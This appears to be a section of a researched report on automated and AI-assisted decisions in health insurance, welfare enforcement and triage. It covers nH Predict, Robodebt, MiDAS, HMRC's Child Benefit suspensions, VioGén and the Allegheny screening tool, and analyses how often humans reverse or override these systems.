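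It is unclear how many reversals are explained by hospitals' careless paperwork, because insurers do not have to publish a reason for each one. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, a companion report, gives overturn rates for inpatient rehabilitation that range from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. If careless paperwork were the main cause, the range would probably be narrower, unless some insurers demand far more documents than others. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, suggested to Connole that insurers should have to explain every reversal, which would largely settle the question.

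Insurers may also reverse a denial for reasons unrelated to its merits. A Medicare Advantage insurer that upholds a denial must send the case to independent review, and losing there hurts the quality rating that the government publishes for its plans. If only a few patients appeal, conceding may be cheaper than defending the decision. Medicaid and Marketplace plans face no automatic outside review, and HHS OIG has suggested that this may help explain why they reverse fewer denials. If so, part of the gap between 67% and 43% comes from the appeals system and would exist even if the original decisions were equally good.

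### Cigna's batch refusals

In March 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported on PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system that the insurer Cigna used on bills for care patients had already received. The software compared the diagnosis on each bill with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis, and sent mismatches to company doctors, who signed the refusals in batches. According to internal records that ProPublica obtained, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

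A doctor cannot read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so if the records are accurate, the software in effect decided the claims and the doctors rubber-stamped its decisions. Cigna responded that the system speeds up payment and does not deny anyone care, because the treatment has already taken place. The patient may still have to pay the bill.

Potter (2026), a prominent critic of the insurance industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that Cigna is defending a California lawsuit over PxDx, whose complaint alleges that doctors denied about one claim a second. The speed is good evidence that the doctors would not have caught an error, but much weaker evidence about how many errors there were, because a simple comparison of codes might be right most of the time.

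### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The other well-documented case concerns nH Predict, a program that forecasts how a patient will recover after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages post-hospital care for several insurers. The program compares the patient with a database of about six million earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how many days the patient will spend in a skilled nursing facility.

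Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023 his estate and others sued in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that UnitedHealth had used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors to end coverage.

Press coverage often gives the program a "90% error rate". Potter traces the number to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Together, these figures would mean that about 0.2% of all denials were reversed, but the error rate can't be calculated from them.

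UnitedHealth Group describes a more limited role for nH Predict in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The company told the court that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, follow patients through treatment and may approve care but not deny it. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool's forecast to plan a patient's discharge and to help decide when to check whether the patient still needs the facility.

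Even on this account, the forecast has some influence, since a coordinator who expects a patient to recover by day 17 may well schedule a check around then, and coverage can end at each check. The stronger claim is that staff had to follow the forecast. Potter cites internal naviHealth documents, first reported by the health news site STAT, that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. In a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) noted that an earlier Senate investigation had also found signs of pressure on employees to follow machine recommendations.

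The inspector general's figures offer the plaintiffs limited support because they cover refusals to admit patients, whereas the lawsuit is largely about ending stays. NaviHealth handled half of all skilled nursing requests in June 2024 and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. LeadingAge blames the algorithm for this record, but UnitedHealth says its coordinators have not used nH Predict for admission requests since May 2023.

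According to the Senate subcommittee, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing admissions was 12.6% in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024. If the company withdrew the tool between those dates, as it says, the withdrawal made little visible difference to admissions. The subcommittee also found that the rate had more than doubled in the two years after UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020. But the purchase also brought new staff and procedures, so the timing alone doesn't show that the software was responsible.

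By September 2026, no court had ruled on whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, required the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how naviHealth evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. The company does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The order left the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions for later in the case.

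At a hearing on 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let the defendants amend their answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, issued in May by Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026), had set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for a motion to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of all affected members and called for the case to be ready for trial in December 2027, but those dates may be delayed too.

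### AI-assisted review in traditional Medicare

On 1 January 2026, CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, began a trial called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial extended prior authorization in traditional Medicare to more services, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. Private companies use AI to help assess the requests. CMS says a qualified clinician must review every denial, according to EFF, a digital rights group that has sued for records about the AI systems.

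Early results are available only for Texas. The companies' process there approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Washington Post figures quoted in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that failed the first assessment, or 58%.

Of the figures here on American health insurance, this one comes closest to showing how often a person disagrees with an AI-assisted assessment. It suggests that the physicians were not simply confirming the assessments they received. However, it does not show how much of the first assessment the software produced, and it covers only a short period in one state. If the physicians saw the requests before any denial was sent, as the CMS rule implies, they were overriding a recommendation rather than reversing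 a provisional action.

Denial and appeal rates for the whole trial are harder to find. Two of the companies referred questions about these rates to CMS, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*. In June 2026, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) released a letter asking CMS for state-by-state figures, including the appeal rate. Hospitals in Washington State have reported longer waits for patients, according to Office of Sen. Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*.

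### Why few people appeal

Nearly nine in ten Medicare Advantage denials go unchallenged, even though 80% of appeals succeed. One explanation is that patients don't know how to appeal or can't face it. Denials accounted for nearly a third of calls to an advice charity's helpline, according to the Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*. Some callers did not know where to begin, and others could not wait for the outcome. Patients who give up without seeking help may understand the process even less. Yaver adds that failing memory makes it hard for some older patients to appeal, and that the relatives who step in are often new to the system and dealing with a family emergency.

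Doctors can appeal for their patients, but many expect to lose, based on past experience. In the American Medical Association's survey for 2023, this was the most common reason physicians gave for not always appealing. Others said that the patient could not wait or that they lacked the staff. The published overturn rates suggest that doctors are too pessimistic about their chances, although they may appeal only their strongest cases and judge the rest correctly.

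Patients and providers also seem to appeal more often when the denied care is more expensive. They appealed 36% of denials for long-term care hospitals, the most expensive of the three kinds of facility, and 18% for skilled nursing, the cheapest. Cost may not be the only reason these rates exceed the 11.5% average, because these patients are usually still in hospital when the denial arrives, with staff at hand who want to arrange the next placement.

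Many people deal with a denial without appealing it. They may accept a different treatment, pay for the care themselves or go without it, and the statistics don't count any of these as a challenge. Patients who win an appeal may also be denied further care later. LeadingAge says that a skilled nursing facility must typically ask the insurer two to four more times during a single stay to continue the patient's care, and the insurer can refuse each time.

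## Welfare payments stopped and debts raised by automated checks

Welfare agencies can cheaply compare their records on millions of people with another department's data. When the two disagree, an agency may stop a payment or demand money back before hearing from the claimant. In the three cases below, from the United Kingdom, Michigan and Australia, officials eventually reviewed actions that nobody had contested. The figures on health insurance appeals don't include such actions.

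These systems matched records and applied fixed rules that people had written, so they were not AI in the current sense. They are still relevant to AI that acts provisionally, because the agency acts first and a single fault repeats in thousands of cases. Fixed rules are in one respect easier to correct, because once a rule is found to be wrong, the agency can look up every case in which it used the rule, whereas the mistakes of a system that learned from examples may have no common cause.

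### Child Benefit and travel records in the United Kingdom

About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, and parents generally have to live in the UK to qualify. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays it, may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so it can easily miss a move abroad. To find families who had moved, HMRC arranged for the Home Office, the interior ministry, to match claimants with passenger details that airlines collect before departure. The match picked out people who appeared to have been away for at least 12 weeks, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog.

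In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll tax records for signs that a flagged claimant still worked in the UK, and dropped the case if they found any. HMRC then suspended payments to 3,656 claimants and found 61% of them ineligible. For the full rollout in 2025, HMRC removed the payroll check from the start of the process because it had to use temporary staff and thought they would find the check too complicated. The travel search also went back five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout began.

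Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended the family's payments at the start of each. Claimants had a month to prove that they lived in the UK, with evidence such as return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a medical summary. Those who had travelled to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received a 14-page form with 73 questions. HMRC ended the benefit if a claimant did not reply.

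The travel data made some ordinary trips look like emigration because they covered only flights and included passengers who had changed their plans. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes a family that flew from London to France for Easter and came home by ferry. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a case in which a child had a seizure at the departure gate. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and returned over the land border from the Republic also seemed never to have come back.

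Most of the suspensions were incorrect, although HMRC initially said it was confident that most were correct, in a statement reproduced by Revenuebenefits, a website about tax credits and benefits. By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible (60%) and 9,300 as ineligible (39%), with about 100 cases still open, according to a letter to Parliament from its chief executive, Marks (2026). In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 claimants (90%) were eligible. HMRC estimates that the exercise nevertheless saved about £60 million.

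The reversal rate depended on when HMRC counted. Claimants had won 93% of the closed cases at the end of December 2025, but only 59% two months later. HMRC had left the people who did not answer its letters and calls until last, and PublicTechnology (2026) reported in January that HMRC presumed they had left the country. Some had not, and the number of ineligible claimants fell by about 300 between March and July as formal review results came in. HMRC also reported 17,000 restored claims in January, well above the final total, and later found recording errors in its early figures, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

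No usable contest rate exists, because HMRC counted calls (more than 22,500) but not how many claimants objected. According to the National Audit Office's figures for April 2026, HMRC restored 5,327 claims because of a payroll check it carried out after the suspensions, and 8,829 because of other confirmations of eligibility. A Treasury minister, Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, had told Parliament that HMRC could not completely separate the two groups. If the split is roughly right, when HMRC stopped the payments it already held the evidence that later cleared more than a third of the eligible families.

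HMRC may have been too generous in some of the reversals. It let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and used a simpler payroll check than in the pilot. The National Audit Office thinks the telephone option probably lowered the standard of evidence. The true error rate could therefore be somewhat lower than the 60% reversal rate.

HMRC could not say how long, on average, families went without the money. It had completed 76% of the enquiries into eligible claimants by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. It had stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, so the remaining 7%, about 1,000 claimants, waited roughly two months or more.

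HMRC also says that its staff, not software, decided on each suspension. If so, the suspensions were not provisional actions in the strict sense. But the staff seem to have had little evidence besides the travel match, because HMRC had removed the check most likely to contradict it.

When HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026, it ran the payroll check first and gave claimants at least a month to reply before suspending payments. The travel data now include ferries and Channel Tunnel trains. By late July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases involved ineligible claimants. The rest were false alarms, but eligible parents who replied in time did not lose any payments. The ineligible share may rise when HMRC closes the cases of people who do not reply, as happened in the first rollout.

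### Fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. One of its main methods used employers' quarterly wage reports. The agency spread the wages evenly over the quarter, so someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits appeared to have been earning and claiming at the same time.

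Michigan's automated unemployment claims system made about 40,000 fraud findings without any human involvement. The accused had to appeal, but state auditors found that in 2014 the agency had not notified people properly, which kept them from appealing in time, according to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). FOX 17 (2016), a local television station, reported that innocent people had been fined tens of thousands of dollars.

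The agency eventually reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from the period. The counts in this table come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Share reversed in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 4,955 | not part of the review |
| Not appealed, computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
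| Not appealed, investigator involved | 22,589 | 44% |

People therefore appealed about 7% of the fraud findings. The auditors found that only 8% of appeals upheld the finding. If that rate held for all 4,955 appealed cases, appeals removed about 4,600 findings, or 7% of the total. The review removed about 44,000 more, or 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed.

Few agencies or companies have produced a figure like that 70%, because it requires re-examining the actions that people accepted. The 92% figure from appeals was higher than 70%, so it overstated how often the system was wrong. But treating the 93% of findings that were not appealed as correct would have been a far worse mistake.

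The agency reversed a much smaller share of the findings that involved an investigator, though these may have been stronger cases from the start. Investigators still let many faulty findings through. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a progress report on these findings, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency attributed 72% of the reversals to averaging quarterly wages, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. A reviewer who accepts the same faulty rule as the computer is unlikely to catch the errors it causes.

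MiDAS was wrong in 85% of all its computer-only findings. The 93% rate often given in press accounts, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported, came from the first batch of cases. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. It also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers were often slow to do so.

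The agency stopped issuing findings made by computer alone in August 2015 but did not finish its review until August 2017, nearly four years after the first cases. By then auditors, reporters and Congressman Sander Levin had pressed it to act. The agency had little financial reason to hurry, because the fund that received penalties and interest had grown from about $3 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016, and the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to balance the state budget. The agency said it would refund more than $20.8 million.

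### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to November 2019, also relied on averaging. For years before the scheme, the welfare department had compared its records with the tax office's and used the results to choose about 20,000 files a year for an officer to examine, according to extracts from the later public inquiry on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). The new scheme was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, according to the same inquiry, as quoted by the campaign group Self-Employed Australia.

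The system took a person's income from tax records, divided it evenly between fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income while on benefits for the other half. The tax records would show A$13,000 for the year, or an average of A$500 a fortnight, so the system would calculate A$500 of undeclared income for every fortnight on benefits.

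Recipients then had to explain the discrepancy, often with payslips or bank statements from years before. If they did not, the department treated the average as their real income and raised a debt. It collected debts by reducing later benefits, seizing tax refunds, taking money from bank accounts and using private debt collectors. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that some people could not answer the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress.

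According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Individual challenges often succeeded. From 2016, the tribunal that hears welfare appeals rejected averaging in 431 cases and accepted it in 114, according to The Canberra Times. Those 545 rulings come to about one for every 800 people with such a debt. Shorten, a government minister, gave a slightly lower figure of 424 rejections in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The share of people who contested their debts would be higher if it included those who asked the department itself to reconsider, but the court and tribunal figures do not count them.

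The rulings did not change the scheme. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that debts from averaging were unlawful, and he reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year. The hearings were private and the decisions unpublished. An appeal would have made the question public, but the department did not appeal and kept averaging. The New Daily (2023) reported that the manager of the department's appeals branch later told the inquiry that she had not read a key ruling, and that nobody could read all 13,000 of the tribunal's decisions each year.

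In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaging alone. Recipients began a class action the same month. In 2020 the government agreed to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and to refund what it had collected. In June 2021 the court approved a settlement that made those promises legally binding and added A$112 million.

The cancelled debts all lacked a legal basis, but some recipients did owe money. When the department recalculated some of the debts from better evidence, it found that about 13,000 people had paid more than they owed, while others owed at least what they had paid. A further group, about 202,000 of the 648,000 class members, had sent in payslips or bank statements, which the department had used instead of an average. They received no money from the 2021 settlement.

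A Royal Commission held a public inquiry from August 2022 to July 2023, after most of the refunds had been made, and made thousands of internal documents public. In 2021 the judge had seen little evidence that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. The new documents supported a claim that some of them knew or did not care, and led to a second settlement, which the Federal Court of Australia approved in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

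### How the reversals came about

| | Child Benefit | MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 23,794 suspensions | 67,739 fraud findings | debts against 433,000 people |
| Known challenges | not counted | 4,955 appealed cases | 545 tribunal rulings on averaging |
| Reversed | about 14,400 | about 44,000, plus successful appeals | all debts from averaging |
| Time from the first actions to most reversals | about 3 months | up to 4 years | about 5 years |

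Most individual appeals in Michigan and Australia succeeded, but they accounted for only a small part of the decisions the agencies eventually reversed. Each appeal settled one person's case and left the rule in use. The agencies made mass reversals only after the rule itself was challenged, by auditors, the press and a congressman in Michigan and by a class action in Australia. The Australian government promised refunds without a court order while the class action was under way, and the court confirmed the promise.

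The Child Benefit case only partly fits the pattern. HMRC reversed most of the wrongful suspensions within weeks or a few months, and it seems to have handled more of them individually than through the bulk payroll check. Outside pressure did matter, since press reports and questions from MPs began in mid-October, as calls from claimants were rising. HMRC probably acted quickly in part because claimants readily notice a missing payment, and it stopped more than 20,000 payments in about six weeks. Robodebt letters, by contrast, went out over four years to people who often had no records to show the sum was wrong.

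All three cases are well documented because they became scandals. They cannot show how often a faulty rule goes unnoticed or how many similar systems work well.

### What repayment did not restore

HMRC backdated the payments it restored, so eligible families eventually received the full amount. But a family that could not pay its rent in October was still in arrears when the money arrived in November or December. HMRC's measures recorded little about such effects. It offered compensation to claimants who could show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 had paid £3,200 to 51 people. HMRC presented this as a sign that the harm was limited, but the figure excludes people who did not ask for compensation, just as a count of appeals excludes people who did not appeal.

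In Michigan, only 13% of the reversals in the agency's progress report led to a refund. The people in the other cases had paid none of the penalty, but they had lived with an official finding of fraud for well over a year.

The harm in Australia was much worse. The New Daily (2026) reports that people lost tax refunds they had counted on and some went without food. It puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. In objections to the first settlement, people described their shame at being called welfare cheats, and a mother told the court that her son had killed himself after receiving a demand. By 2026 the Federal Court of Australia had evidence of many deaths connected to the debts.

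The second settlement provides up to A$475 million for harm that the refunds did not cover. People who repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without further proof or ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if the debt contributed to that death. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says individually assessed payments should begin in mid-2028, about thirteen years after the scheme started.

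The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that staff should not collect a debt while the person is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows them to. HMRC's month of notice also leaves the money with the claimant while the question is open. Both protections depend on the claimant responding, so they do little for someone who never sees the letter or cannot cope with it.

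## Triage: risk scores and priority levels that staff may change

Triage means sorting people by urgency or risk when there is not enough help for everyone at once. It is a provisional action when software assigns a priority level that takes effect unless staff change it. Parents notice when Child Benefit stops, but people whom software has placed low in a queue may never find out. They seldom know enough to complain, so correcting a wrong level depends mostly on staff.

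In three European systems, staff reportedly changed at most 5% of the levels the software assigned. In a child protection office in Pennsylvania, staff went against about a third of the software's strongest recommendations.

### Spain's risk levels for victims of domestic violence

Since 2007, police in most of Spain have used the VioGén system to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer interviews her, looks for other evidence and fills in a form, and the software turns the answers into a risk level. According to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a high level leads to police patrols and tracking of the aggressor, while a low one leads mainly to follow-up calls.

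Officials told the newspaper that police accept the score about 95% of the time. Eticas (2024), an organisation that audits algorithms, gives the same percentage in its audit of VioGén, citing a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. The officials may have been repeating that older figure, though a newer count could have produced the same result.

Officers can raise a risk level but not lower it. The Interior Ministry's current protocol, *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025), contains this rule, and *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) describes the same rule under the 2019 protocol. A case therefore counts as agreement even if the officer thinks the level is too high. The 95% agreement figure may also leave out some increases. Under the current protocol, officers have up to 72 hours to fill in the form again as information arrives, and only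 the last version counts, so an officer who doubts a score could reconsider a borderline answer instead of overriding the result.

An official book on the system, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, explains that police can accept many false alarms because many of the protective measures concern the victim and hardly restrict the accused man's rights. But police cannot accept many missed dangers among women rated low risk.

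A 5% override rate does not show that officers rubber-stamp the scores. Martínez Garay reanalyses a 2016 validation study of 407 cases, with these results after three months:

| VioGén's rating | Women | Reported new violence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appreciable risk | 211 | 3 | 1.4% |
| Low, medium or high risk | 196 | 17 | 8.7% |

An officer who knew what would happen over the next three months would have raised only three of the 211 lowest ratings. New reports in the whole sample rose from 20 at three months to 49 at six, and the Interior Ministry told The New York Times that 8% of women at the lowest level and 14% of those at the next one had reported further harm. An attack does not prove that a low rating was wrong, because some women at low risk are still attacked. A better test of the officers would be whether the women whose levels they raised faced more danger than the women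 whose levels they left unchanged, although extra protection would complicate that comparison by preventing some attacks.

Critics have concentrated on murders. The New York Times identified the risk scores of 98 women who were later killed, and 55 of them (56%) had been at the two lowest levels. But 83% of the 92,000 active cases in 2024 were at those levels, so the murdered women were more likely than others to have had a higher rating. This suggests that the scores contain some information about lethal danger, though the comparison is rough because the murders date from earlier years. The ministry objects that some killings came more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner.

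The officer who reviewed Lobna Hemid's risk score had little information beyond the answers used to calculate it, and so had little basis for disagreeing with it. In January 2022 Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. An officer answered VioGén's 35 questions, the system rated her at low risk, and police accepted the rating. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. A police report noted that she was tired and wanted to end the interview. Neighbours who had heard her screams, and staff at her children's school who had seen signs of trouble, told the newspaper that police had not interviewed them.

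A judge can provide a second check, but may rely on the same score. In 2016 VioGén gave Stefany González Escarraman, whose husband had punched and choked her, the lowest risk rating. The next day a judge refused a restraining order, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. However, Martínez Garay, whose team interviewed several judges, found that they generally give the score limited weight.

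The data on repeat violence also depend on who goes back to the police. In a ministry sample from 2019, 18% of women born in Spain reported new violence within a year, compared with 9% of women born abroad. If the reports were complete, this would justify lower ratings for women born abroad. But between 2015 and 2021, relative to population, foreign-born women who had already gone to the police were about five times as likely to be killed by a partner as Spanish-born women who had done so. The foreign-born women were less than twice as likely to have a rating of medium or above. Martínez Garay suggests that immigrant women may be less willing to report a second attack, partly because they fear deportation. She also cautions that VioGén may not be at fault, because courts decide on the strongest protective measures.

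VioGén does schedule reviews. Police must reassess an extreme-risk case within 72 hours, a high-risk case within seven days and a medium-risk case within 30. Low-risk cases can wait 60 days, or 90 if no court measures are in force. Police therefore re-examine low-risk cases least often, even though a missed danger is most likely to go unnoticed in them. However, new violence or a breach of a court order triggers a fresh assessment.

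The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that the ministry had revised the system. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad abolished the lowest risk level, noting that serious attacks had sometimes followed a finding of no appreciable risk. Officers must now tell a woman her level and the main reasons for it, which gives her something to contest. Before the change, victims rarely knew that an algorithm was involved. One woman, Luz, had repeatedly received low ratings because fear and shame kept her from telling police everything. Her level rose to extreme after she worked with a specialist lawyer.

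### Prisoners in Catalonia and the unemployed in Poland

Catalonia's prisons use software called RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, the risk that a prisoner will commit a violent offence after release. At the end of 2024, staff had assessed 6,805 of the region's 8,488 inmates with it, according to the Catalan newspaper Ara. The software rates the risk as low, medium or high, and the rating informs decisions on parole and temporary release. Professionals make the final decision and can disagree with the software, but their evaluations match its rating in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

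The commonly quoted figure that staff change about 3% of RisCanvi's ratings deserves little confidence. Gemma Galdon Clavell, whose organisation Eticas audited RisCanvi, told Euronews (2024) that there was no measurement of how people handle the algorithm's suggestions. Interviews for the audit also showed that front-line staff were confused about how the final risk level is reached, which makes it harder for them to find faults in a rating.

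Prisoners might not benefit if staff overrode the software more often. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient than prison officials. Martínez Garay found that it identifies low-risk prisoners fairly well but produces many false alarms, and that prosecutors tend to give medium and high ratings great weight without allowing for those errors. If staff and prosecutors leave most of these ratings unchanged, false alarms can keep people in prison who would not have reoffended. Nobody can observe this mistake directly, because a prisoner who stays inside has no chance to show that the forecast was wrong.

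Poland introduced a simpler system in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk asked each person standard questions, chose from a fixed list of answers and entered them into a computer, which calculated the profile. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a German research institute. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. Profile I covered 2% of the unemployed, profile II 65% and profile III 33%.

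Clerks reportedly changed fewer than 1% of the profiles. HIIG notes that the rules made changes difficult, so the figure is a poor measure of how often clerks agreed with the profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group that collected statistics from 100 labour offices, called for such a right. Because the unemployed could not appeal and clerks could not easily intervene, the reversal rate would have been close to zero however many profiles were wrong. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

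### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Staff decide whether to "screen in" each call, which means sending a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to estimate how likely a child is to be placed outside the home or reported again. It shows one score from 1 to 20 for the family, based on the highest-scoring child.

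When the placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". An investigation then goes ahead unless the call worker decides against it and a supervisor approves. This is the closest the system comes to a provisional action, since the score is only advice for other calls.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some scores. Faulty database queries had returned zeros, so a family with a long history in the records could appear to have none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment, a comparison created by chance that researchers could not ethically set up. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the launch, excluding calls the county was legally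 required to investigate and calls about families already under investigation.

The tool changed which calls the county investigated. The county still investigated about 45% of calls overall, probably because that was as many as it had staff for. Among calls that a correct calculation would have labeled mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after.

Staff still overrode the label often, declining to investigate 34% of the calls that carried it. Among calls that carried it by mistake, they declined 43% and investigated 57%. The gap between 34% and 43% is a better measure of their ability to detect the fault than the 43% alone, because staff also declined many correctly labelled calls for other reasons, such as what the caller had said or a recent investigation of the same family.

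Staff did much better when scores were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Calls that should have carried the mandatory label were about as likely to lead to an investigation whether or not the displayed score was far too low. In the same 11 to 15 band, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others, which supports the staff's choices.

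Call workers could do this because they had the original records. The fault corrupted the score's inputs, but the family's history was still correct in the county's database, and staff could also use information from the call. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired later, who had never worked without a score, would catch as many errors.

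The study counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the tool should have calculated. It therefore shows that staff could compensate for bad inputs, but it cannot show how well they would notice a correctly calculated score that was a poor forecast. Some recalculated scores also differed because information about the adults in a family had changed since the call, although De-Arteaga and colleagues think this mattered less than the fault.

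### Hospital queues and breast screening

In emergency departments, a nurse normally assigns each arriving patient a priority. Many American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels. Where AI assists, it typically suggests a level and the nurse chooses one, so this is ask-first approval.

When a nurse changes the triage level an AI suggested, the nurse may be the one who is wrong. In 2023, Sax and colleagues published a study of 5.3 million visits to Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in northern California, and judged that about a third of patients had received the wrong level, usually one that was too urgent. A useful study of AI triage therefore has to count how often nurses change the suggestion and also track patients' outcomes, such as whether they needed intensive care or emergency surgery. A level that is not urgent enough does the most harm, because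 the patient may deteriorate in the waiting room before anyone reassesses them.

Breast screening is a clearer case of software setting a priority by itself. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, so the trial tested more than the sorting.

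| MASAI trial | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings by radiologists. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, AI-supported screening was no worse, within the trial's preset margin, on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. The small difference in its favour could be due to chance.

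If the software wrongly gives a cancer a low score, the single radiologist who examines the image can still catch it and call the woman back. But that radiologist also sees the score, and laboratory studies suggest that a wrong AI rating can sway even experienced readers. No second radiologist reads the image. If the first one misses the cancer, detection depends on the woman noticing a symptom or on her next screening, usually about two years later.

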